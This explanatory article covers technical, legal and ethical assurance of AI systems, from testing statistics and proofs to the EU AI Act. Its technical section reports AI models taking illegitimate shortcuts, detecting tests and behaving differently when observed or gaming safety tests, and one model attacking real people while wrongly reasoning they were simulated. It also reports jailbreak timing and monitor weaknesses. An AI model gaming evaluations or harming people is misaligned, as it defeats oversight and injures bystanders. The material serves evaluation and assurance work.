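# Technical, Legal and Ethical Assurance of AI Systems

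## What assurance is and how the three kinds are told apart

AI assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence in a claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The claim may be that a hospital's software detects nine out of ten tumours, that a recruitment tool complies with discrimination law, or that a company's chatbot follows the principles published on the company's website. The people who rely on such a claim can rarely check it themselves. A hospital does not see the data its supplier used to train the software, and a rejected job applicant may not even know that software sorted the applications. So someone else examines the system, or the organisation behind it, compares the findings with set criteria and reports the result.

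Assurance is an old idea in accounting. From 1844, British law required company directors to give investors audited accounts, because investors could not watch the managers who held their money. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) notes that the term has since spread to cyber security and quality management. AI assurance is still unsettled. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute said it has no fixed definition at a conference held by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales and reported in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025). Mark Cankett of the accounting firm Deloitte pointed out at the same event that finance has had more than 200 years to build its methods.

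Assurance of AI systems comes in three overlapping kinds. Technical assurance checks measurable properties such as accuracy, robustness, security and safety. Legal assurance checks that a system and its use comply with applicable law. Ethical assurance checks a system against principles that go beyond legal requirements. A system that passes one kind of assurance may still fail the others.

### The parts of an engagement

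Accountants have set out in great detail what assurance consists of. Their general standard is ISAE 3000 (Revised), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), and national bodies republish it, as in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). It covers subjects as different as value for money and compliance with a statute. Sustainability reports will move to a separate standard for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that ISAE 3000 will still apply to most other subjects outside the financial statements, so an accountant who provides assurance on an AI system would normally work under it.

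Suppose a company offers a hospital a program that marks chest X-rays that seem to show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. The company claims that the program marks at least 90 per cent of the X-rays that do show one. Before buying the program, the hospital wants a testing firm to check this claim and report on it. Every engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties. Here the company is the responsible party, which is accountable for what is being examined. The testing firm is the assurer (accountants say "practitioner"), and the hospital is the intended user of the report.

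Patients are missing from that list. Intended users are the people the assurer expects to use the report. If possible readers have a broad range of interests, the assurer may narrow the group to major stakeholders with significant interests in common. Patients, who bear the risk of a missed lung, can therefore fall outside the engagement.

The check also needs a subject, a baseline, evidence and a conclusion. The subject is what the assurer examines, here the program's performance on the hospital's films. The baseline (accountants say "criteria") is what the assurer compares it with, here the 90 per cent figure and rules for counting, such as who decides whether a film shows a collapsed lung. The evidence is the information the assurer uses to make the comparison, and the conclusion goes into a written report. In a "direct" engagement, the assurer measures the program. In an "attestation"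 engagement, someone else, often the company itself, has already measured it, and the assurer judges whether the result is materially wrong. A hospital reading an attestation report should therefore consider who ran the original tests.

Under ISAE 3000, an assurer must decline the work if no suitable baseline is available, unless the law compels acceptance. A suitable baseline is relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough for different assurers to reach reasonably consistent results with it. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one assessor might measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by repeat purchases within three months. The same firm may do well on one measure and badly on the other. Where only part of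 a subject has a suitable baseline, the assurer can report on that part alone, and may have to warn readers that the report does not cover the rest. An instruction that the X-ray program "be fair" would be too vague, but "detection rates for men and women differ by no more than three percentage points" would probably qualify as a baseline for that one aspect of fairness.

Engineers start from the claim instead. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current edition of a vocabulary standard with the number 15026-1, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim in this sense is a true-or-false statement about a property, and it can set limits on five things:

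- the value of the property (the detection rate is at least 90 per cent);
- the uncertainty about that value (with 95 per cent confidence);
- the period for which the claim holds (the next twelve months);
- the conditions under which it holds (adult films from this hospital's two scanners, with the current version of the program);
- the uncertainty about the period and the conditions themselves.

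The first item alone gives the supplier an impressive number but leaves out most of what the hospital needs to know. Szpruch made a similar point to the accountants, that nobody can evaluate a system without being absolutely clear about its exact use. "The program is safe" is too vague to count as a claim. Evidence can't prove a claim without an argument connecting the two, and engineers often set out the claim, argument and evidence together in a document called an assurance case.

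Some definitions are much wider. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, in which assurance is a process for "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout a system's life. Managing a risk involves changing the system, whereas an assurer in the accountants' sense reports on it. An assurer who had also repaired the system would be judging their own repairs, which the accountants' ethics code calls self-review and lists among the threats to an assurer's independence. The narrow sense is more useful to anyone who has a report and wants to know what it proves.

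### Reasonable and limited assurance

An assurer may give an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. Accountants call the chance of this "engagement risk", and ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels of assurance by how far the assurer reduces it.

For reasonable assurance, the assurer reduces the risk of error to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the organisation has complied, in all material respects, with a given law. For limited assurance, the assurer does less work, accepts a higher risk of error and uses a double negative, stating that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the organisation has not complied. With the X-ray program, reasonable assurance might mean running it on a large fresh sample of the hospital's films and testing the controls that keep test films out of the training data. Limited assurance might mean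 interviewing the company's engineers and looking for odd patterns in the results they supply.

Under the standard, the level of assurance ordinarily cannot be quantified, and limited assurance covers a wide range. It must be likely to raise users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount, but it can fall anywhere from just above that minimum to just short of reasonable assurance. The report must therefore summarize the work done, because readers need the summary to judge how much assurance the conclusion provides. An assurer who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. The assurer should instead qualify the conclusion ("except for..."), decline to give one, or withdraw. If the subject falls short of the baseline in a way that is both material and pervasive, the conclusion is adverse.

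Even reasonable assurance is less than absolute, because assurers test samples, use judgement, and rely on evidence that is mostly persuasive rather than conclusive. A favourable report on an organisation's controls describes the past, and ISAE 3000 suggests including a warning that conditions may change and compliance may slip. This warning matters more for AI than for a set of accounts. A supplier can replace the model behind the X-ray program a month after the tests, and the assurer's conclusion would then apply only to the old model.

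### Audit, certification, impact assessment, evaluation

Several other terms are closely related to assurance. An audit examines a system or organisation against a baseline and is carried out by someone operationally independent of the people being examined. Certification compares a product, process or person with an established standard and results in a certificate if the standard is met. An impact assessment tries to anticipate a system's effects on people's health, rights, income or surroundings. An impact evaluation looks for such effects once the system is in use.

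The last three of these follow *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body. Usage in the field is looser. Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) told the ICAEW conference that BSI usually says "conformity assessment" where others say "assurance", and divides it into testing for products and certification for organisations. The UK government guide uses "conformity assessment" more narrowly, to mean demonstrating that a product meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market. When AI developers say "evaluation", they mostly mean running tests on a model, without considering its effects on people.

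### Three baselines

The three kinds of assurance differ only in the baseline of the audit, which can be a technical specification, a legal requirement or a voluntary ethical principle. A technical audit of the X-ray program could check whether it marks 90 per cent of the collapsed lungs. A legal audit could check whether the hospital's use of it complies with the law on medical devices and personal data. An ethical audit could check whether the hospital keeps its public promise that any patient may ask for a reading without software. Any combination of passes and failures is possible.

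The three kinds of assurance overlap much more in the evidence they use than in the questions they address. A lawyer deciding whether a system discriminates needs the statistics that a technical assurer would produce, and an ethical assurer will seldom approve a system that fails at its task or breaks the law. The three are best thought of as a continuum with different focal points. The distinction is still worth making because the kinds differ in who can settle a dispute about the baseline. The buyer and the supplier can rewrite a specification, and a court can rule on what a statute means, but nobody has comparable authority over an ethical principle.

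Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Commission's independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission set up the group in June 2018, and its first task was to draft ethics guidelines (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group presented them on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft, according to the announcement on the website of TALP (2019), a language-technology centre in Barcelona. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The AI Standards Hub's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, adds that each component is necessary but none is sufficient, and that where they conflict "society should endeavour to align them", but it does not explain how.

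The 2019 formula does not quite match the three kinds of assurance. "Robust" has a social as well as a technical meaning, so it covers more than a technical test would. The formula also describes what a system ought to be, whereas assurance concerns what somebody has checked. A system can be lawful even if nobody has examined it, and can turn out to be unlawful even after passing a legal audit.

*Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022) uses a similar trio to define a profession's work: "assessing, mitigating, and assuring an algorithm's legality, ethics, and safety". It treats assurance as the step at which someone declares that a system conforms to predetermined standards, practices or regulations. Its checks, however, fall under four engineering headings: performance and robustness, bias and discrimination, interpretability and explainability, and privacy. Bias belongs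 to all three kinds, since it is a statistic, a possible breach of the law and a possible injustice. The article offers a taxonomy and calls for an industry, but it reports no audit results to show how well the scheme works, and two of its three authors had co-founded Holistic AI, a company that sells such audits. The trio was still in use in 2025, when Szpruch's working description of assurance was an evaluation of AI against declared objectives and against legal, technical and ethical requirements.

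Ward and colleagues offer an alternative to dividing assurance into technical, legal and ethical kinds. They reviewed about 50 assurance documents and identified 11 categories of need and 66 more specific ones, among them "secure", "private" and "equitable". Legal compliance falls under "governable", while "transparent" appears under several headings. A developer who wants a checklist of things that can go wrong may well prefer this scheme. It is less helpful for reading an assurance report, because "private" could mean a measured rate of data leakage, compliance with data-protection law or a promise to customers, and the reader needs to know which of these the assurer checked.

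### Two other ways to divide the field

Some assurers test a system by feeding it inputs, recording the outputs and drawing inferences from them. Outsiders can often do this without the supplier's permission, for instance by sending simulated users to a search engine. This method is good at detecting discrimination but poor at finding its source. Other assurers examine how an organisation gathers data, trains staff, tests before release and monitors afterwards. That can expose the source of a fault, but the assurer needs the organisation's cooperation, and an organisation with orderly procedures can still produce a bad product. BSI's certificates against ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, are of this second kind. As McGarr explained, they cover an organisation's whole approach to AI, so a buyer can't learn the error rate of a particular product from them.

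CDEI divided assurance differently in 2021, into compliance assurance and risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard. It includes formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a requirement), compliance audits and certification. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. It includes impact assessments and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. CDEI thought independent third parties were essential to compliance assurance but optional in risk assurance, where the person conducting it makes the judgement. It complained that people kept confusing the two, expecting impact assessments to establish compliance and audits to achieve "loftier goals".

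Both lines run straight across the three kinds. Every cell of this table holds a piece of work that an assurer could take on.

| | Outputs, fixed standard | Outputs, open question | Organisation, fixed standard | Organisation, open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Measure the error rate against a specified maximum | Red-team the system for unforeseen failures | Check test records against a development standard | Ask which faults the team's methods would miss |
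| **Legal** | Compute a bias figure that a law prescribes | Probe advert delivery for possible discrimination | Check that the records the law demands exist | Assess the data-protection risks of a planned use |
| **Ethical** | Test explanations against the company's published promise | Ask affected people which outputs harm them | Check product decisions against published principles | Ask whose interests the choice of purpose neglected |

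The boundary between compliance and risk assurance can also move. CDEI classed the bias audit as risk assurance and modelled it on the classic experiment in which researchers send out two equally good CVs under names that suggest different ethnic origins. Later in 2021, New York City enacted a law that requires a yearly independent bias audit for the use of certain hiring tools. A bias audit becomes a compliance check once rules specify what the auditor must calculate.

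Whether open-ended inquiry counts as assurance is debatable. The UK government guide states that "Without standards we have advice, not assurance", which, taken literally, would exclude most of what CDEI had called risk assurance three years earlier. Accountants would agree in many cases and call it consulting. Yet the same guide lists risk assessments and impact assessments among its assurance techniques. The sensible test is whether the work supports the claim being made. A red team that worked for two weeks and found four failures has good grounds for saying what it tried and what it found. It has much weaker grounds for saying that no fifth failure exists, and a supplier who cites its report as evidence of that is claiming more than the work supports.

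### How large, how lawful, how acceptable

People discussing AI tend to confuse three questions about risk, and the X-ray program can show how they differ. Suppose the hospital takes 20,000 chest films a year and 1 per cent of them, 200, show a collapsed lung. If the program marks 90 per cent of these, it leaves 20 unmarked. If radiologists read the unmarked films later the same day and catch 15 of the 20 in time, five patients a year get treatment too late.

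That mostly answers how large the risk is. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines the level of a risk as its magnitude, a combination of consequences and their likelihood, and residual risk as what remains after treatment, which here is the radiologists' second look. Technical assurance can supply much of the evidence.

None of those figures shows whether the use is lawful. If the program lacks an approval that medical device law requires, its use is unlawful even if it never misses a case. It may also miss many cases despite having every approval. An assurer can offer an opinion on compliance, but under ISAE 3000 the final decision on whether an act breaks the law belongs to a court or similar body. In the European Union, following harmonised standards gives a presumption of compliance, which is weaker than a ruling.

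A lawful program with a small residual risk may still be unacceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on how long patients waited before the hospital bought it, whether another radiologist would have done more good for the same money, and who the five patients are. Many people would judge the same total of five differently if most of those patients belonged to a group that was scarce in the training data.

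Engineering has a similar term, "tolerable risk", which other standards call acceptable risk. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines it as a level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Whether a risk is tolerable in this sense is a fact about what a society accepts. Acceptability concerns a harder question, whether it is right to impose the risk, especially on people who had no say in it. That question can easily end up in technical documents. The UK government guide lists the kinds of standard that can support a bias audit, and it places the question "Is some bias acceptable?" under product and performance requirements. Koshiyama and colleagues advise the algorithm's designer to find acceptable boundaries between bias and performance by talking to the business and end users and by studying best practice, standards and regulations. The end users of a hiring tool are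 recruiters, so this advice does not tell the designer to consult the applicants it rejects.

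## Technical assurance: what tests and proofs can show

A technical assessment starts with a claim about something measurable and ends with a judgement of how well the evidence supports it. In the hospital example, the claim is that the X-ray program has a detection rate of at least 90 per cent.

### One assessment, step by step

The testing firm first has to state the property in full, including how often the program marks films that show no collapsed lung. Without that rate, the firm could not rule out a program that finds every collapsed lung by marking every film, which would be useless. Of the hospital's 20,000 films a year, 19,800 show no collapsed lung. If the program wrongly marks 5 per cent of those, radiologists get 990 false marks a year along with 180 correct ones, and a patient with a collapsed lung may wait behind several patients without one. The firm also writes down the operating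 conditions, including the scanners and the program's version.

The firm next chooses the films for the test. A random draw of 1,000 would contain only about ten collapsed lungs, too few to estimate the detection rate well. The firm therefore takes every film with a diagnosed collapsed lung from the past two years, 400 in all, and adds a random selection of the others to measure false marks. It leaves out any film that the supplier used in training. Two radiologists read each film separately and a third settles their disagreements, but any mistakes they make will affect the measured rates. The archive also lacks collapsed lungs that nobody diagnosed, so the sample leans towards easier cases. The detection rate can also be much lower for some group of patients than it is overall.

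Suppose the program marks 376 of the 400, or 94 per cent. Another 400 films would have given a slightly different figure, so the firm reports a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in at least 95 of every 100 such studies. Here the interval runs from about 91 to 96 per cent, all above the threshold of 90, so the claim holds up. If the firm had found the same 94 per cent in only 100 films, the interval would have run from about 87 to 98 per cent, and the claim would have been unproven.

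After the purchase, the hospital can keep comparing the program's marks with the radiologists' final readings, but this reveals a decline only slowly. About 17 collapsed lungs turn up each month. A program that still detects 94 per cent of them will miss about one, and a program that has slipped to 85 per cent will miss two or three. One bad month is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and the hospital would need roughly half a year of films to distinguish the two rates with any confidence.

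### What other tests add

The firm tested the program on the hospital's own films. Many published figures about AI come instead from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A benchmark lets people compare systems on the same tasks, and anyone can rerun it cheaply. The hospital could use one to cut a list of ten programs to three before paying for a test on its own films.

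In a robustness test, the tester deliberately changes the inputs and records whether the outputs change. The firm could darken the films, tilt them or add the noise of a worn detector. This extends the evidence beyond the conditions in the sample, though less far than engineers in other fields would expect. If a beam holds ten tonnes, an engineer can infer that it will hold five. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that software does not allow this kind of inference because digital systems map inputs to outputs discontinuously. Failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. A program that copes with a film darkened by 20 per cent may therefore still fail on the same film darkened by 10 per cent.

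Red teaming can provide evidence of how much effort an attacker needs to bypass a model's safety rules. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed its red teamers as they searched for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round those rules. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the search took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly 40 times as long. Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Search time is a fair measure of the effort an attacker needs, but it doesn't show how often the model fails with ordinary users, because red teamers pick inputs they expect to work.

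Monitoring is the only one of these methods that supplies evidence from real use, but that evidence comes last, when people are already exposed to the system's mistakes. Developers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, commonly have the agent's actions and written reasoning reviewed by a second model, which can block a harmful step or call in a human. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of these techniques are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood".

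### Proofs

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, whereas formal verification can cover every input of a given kind because it is a mathematical proof. For one chest X-ray, a proof might establish that no change in brightness of up to 2 per cent would alter the program's decision. Littlewood and Strigini describe two broader uses: proving that a design has some property, for instance that a certain output appears only when two modules agree, and proving that the finished program is consistent with its formal specification.

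They also give two reasons for caution. First, a proof may contain a mistake, and discovering it tells us nothing about how often the system fails. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second problem is harder to solve, because a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the world. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reproduces older US Department of Defense definitions that distinguish verification from validation. A proof can settle verification, which determines whether an implementation accurately represents its developer's description, but not validation, which determines how accurately the model represents the world.

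The gap is very wide for the X-ray program. Nobody can state, as a condition on pixel values, when a film shows a collapsed lung. If someone could, the hospital would have little need for a program that learns from examples. People can prove related properties, such as stability under small changes, but a stable program can still give wrong answers.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 2011 look back at the 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that proof tools had improved but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. The literature on AI assurance had a similar weakness ten years later. Batarseh and colleagues found more than 200 papers with assurance methods and scored them on ten one-point criteria, two of which gave a paper a point if its authors declared success.

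### How much testing a claim needs

Some failures should be so rare that a good system has none during a test. Suppose the supplier claims the program attaches a mark to the wrong patient's film less than once in 1,000 films. If the firm runs the program on *n* films and finds no mix-up, how large must *n* be to support the claim?

Let *p* be the chance of failure on any one film. The chance of no failure on one film is 1 − *p*, and the chance of no failure on *n* independent films is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A program that only just breaks the claim has *p* = 0.001. The firm wants such a program to slip through the test no more than 5 per cent of the time, so it requires

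(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Take logarithms of both sides and divide by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.001 the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the firm needs 2,995 films. When *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure (95% confidence) | Time to collect that many films at this hospital |
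|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 or 6 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 weeks |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 18 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 150 years |

If the results include one mix-up, the firm needs about 4,700 films to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. It should also settle its test plan before it starts, because a tester who keeps extending the run until the result looks good will pass too many bad systems.

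The 95 per cent describes how reliably the test rejects bad systems, not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what one believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini prefer to include that prior belief in the calculation. They find that, for an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance, a system that has run for a certain time without failure has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. That observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

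### Where testing runs out

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used an aviation target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in about ten billion hours. A tester would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

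Fixing faults as they appear does not close the gap, because frequent faults show up early and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except another long run without failure.

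Engineers have also tried redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested this assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than the assumption predicted. Part of the reason, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. The same doubt applies when one AI model monitors another, because two models with similar training may well have the same weaknesses. If an agent goes wrong in 1 task in 1,000 and its monitor overlooks 1 fault in 100, the rate of undetected faults will be 1 in 100,000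 tasks only if the monitor does no worse on the tasks where the agent goes wrong.

Cheap computing has helped more. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that testers could simulate very large numbers of runs, but thought this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the means of deciding whether each run passed. A short script can check for the wrong-patient error, but checking for missed lungs requires somebody to know the right answer for each film. If the radiologists mislabel 1 film in 500, a test on three million films will show about 6,000 apparent errors even if the program is perfect.

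None of this sets a universal limit on the reliability that testing can show. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system with one input a day met the aviation target, provided that each test took a tenth of a second. They thought that few systems that control machinery in real time were of this kind. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Other writers had attributed to Littlewood and Strigini a ceiling of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but the two replied that they had never proposed one and that it would be absurd to apply the same limit to all systems.

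Few suppliers of AI products claim a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and heavy use can turn even a low rate into many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. A chatbot that passed a test for 1 failure in 10,000 could still produce 1,000 failures if it answered ten million questions a day. The total also depends on the definition of failure, and the paper uses three. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish.

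### Test questions and real use

The formula for *n* holds only if the test inputs resemble those the system receives in use, the trials are independent and the system does not change. All three conditions are doubtful for current AI systems.

Benchmarks often fail the condition of resemblance. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The review filtered 46,114 papers from leading conferences by keyword and with the help of a language model, and 29 experts coded the remaining papers. It examined construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. For example, the well-known benchmark GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the key. People read that score as a measure of reasoning in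 several steps. Whether it measures such reasoning depends on what else can produce a right answer, such as having seen the problem before.

The reviewers found weaknesses at most stages. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Almost two in five relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of whatever data is easily available. More than 40 per cent reused material from earlier benchmarks, which makes it more likely that the questions were in a model's training data. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most readers could not have distinguished between 100 films and 400. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was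 valid.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The papers also stop at 2024, and designers may have improved since. Still, coding errors would have to be very large to turn 16 per cent into a majority.

Even a valid test goes out of date when conditions change, for example if the hospital buys a third scanner or begins to take films from a children's clinic. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to describe the relationship between environments. The hospital's practical remedy is to repeat the test on a new sample from the new scanner.

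### Trials that repeat and systems that change

A tester of a chatbot can produce 3,000 prompts by writing 100 questions and rewording each one 30 times. The results are not independent, because a model that handles one wording safely will probably handle many of the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each cluster and *r* is the correlation within it. With clusters of 30 and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 3,000 prompts count as about 190 independent trials. A test with no failures would then support a failure rate below roughly 1 in 60, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent trials would support. The X-ray test has the same weakness if several films come from one patient.

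Updates raise a harder problem, because retraining a model may change its behaviour anywhere, whereas software engineers know which lines a repair has altered. A customer who uses the model over the internet may not even hear of the change. Results can differ considerably between neighbouring versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable model a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Version 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs and version 5.2 in 34 per cent. This was an improvement, but an assurer who had tested only 5.1 would have had no grounds for predicting it. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials returns to zero after an update. An assurer who carries over the old results needs some argument that the new version is similar enough, and Littlewood and Strigini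 knew of no convincing measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a program that reads X-rays, a language model can detect signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves differently when it detects these signs, the test doesn't show how it will behave in real use, even if the questions closely resemble real ones.

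Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being observed. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models.

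The 96 per cent does not measure how far the results are off, because a model may consider that it might be in a test and then behave exactly as it would have otherwise. There is less evidence on how far the results are off, and it is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with the same models in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, with correct and false descriptions moving the results in opposite directions.

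peralice got a different result by adding one line to the shortcut task, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57 to 53. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the line did mention what the benchmark measured, so the result may be compatible with OpenAI's.

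Anthropic has looked inside its models for the effect of test awareness. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge connected internal signs of this awareness with a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from the company's documentation and objects that they don't show what readers most need to know, which is whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

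Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, but does not show how it behaves in real use, which is what the user wants to know. Comparing the two directly works better, and OpenAI has begun to do this. The comparison requires records of real use, which outside assessors often cannot see.

Excusing bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was at stake would also be a mistake. During an AISI security test in July 2026, an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real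 people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### What a pass establishes

If the testing firm passes the X-ray program, the hospital may conclude that this version very probably detects at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs of the kind that doctors diagnose, on adult films like those in the hospital's archive. This is much more than a buyer would know from the supplier's brochure alone.

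A requirement such as 90 per cent comes from a judgement about how much harm is tolerable and what the alternative is, not from the 400 films. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours means, for one critical system, about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Somebody had to judge that risk tolerable. They thought a far less strict standard might be enough for robotic surgery, since human surgeons fail fairly often.

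The confidence level is a choice too. A program that makes 1 mix-up in 10,000 films, and so is ten times more reliable than the claim requires, would still fail the test with 2,995 films about one time in four. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. For a fixed number of films, the firm can lower one risk only by raising the other. A larger sample lowers both but costs more.

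When no one can show that a system meets a required threshold, a buyer may be tempted to read more into the tests than they support. Littlewood and Strigini would prefer to relax the requirement openly, at least for the system's early life, because the decision would then be "rightly cast in socio-political terms of acceptable risk".

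## Legal assurance: how compliance is shown and what it proves

Legislators often make this kind of decision about risk. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Apart from its outright bans, its most demanding rules are for systems it classes as "high-risk". These rules set out in detail how suppliers must show compliance.

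Conformity assessment comes from product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. The maker of a lift, for example, must put it through this assessment before selling it. The AI Act applies the same idea to software, including software used to decide who gets a job interview, where the danger is discrimination rather than physical injury.

### The high-risk route, step by step

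Suppose the hospital with the X-ray program is in the EU. The program's supplier, which the Act calls the provider, first has to classify it. Software can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. The product rule covers AI that is a product regulated by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside check of the product. The X-ray program falls under this rule because medical device law generally requires an outside check of software that informs a diagnosis. The purpose rule covers systems intended for eight sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing.

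A provider can exempt its system from the purpose rule by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider must record its reasons and register the system, and the authorities may ask to see the record. Systems that profile people can't be exempted this way.

Next, the provider works out what the Act requires of its system.

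| Articles | Requirement | What the X-ray supplier would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Foreseeable harms, such as a late diagnosis, and a measure against each |
| 10 | Data quality | Training and test films that represent the intended patients well enough |
| 11 and 12 | Technical file and automatic logs | A description of the design and tests, and a record of the program's operation |
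| 13 | Instructions for users | The detection rate, and any patients for whom it is lower |
| 14 | Human oversight | A radiologist's ability to understand and overrule the marks |
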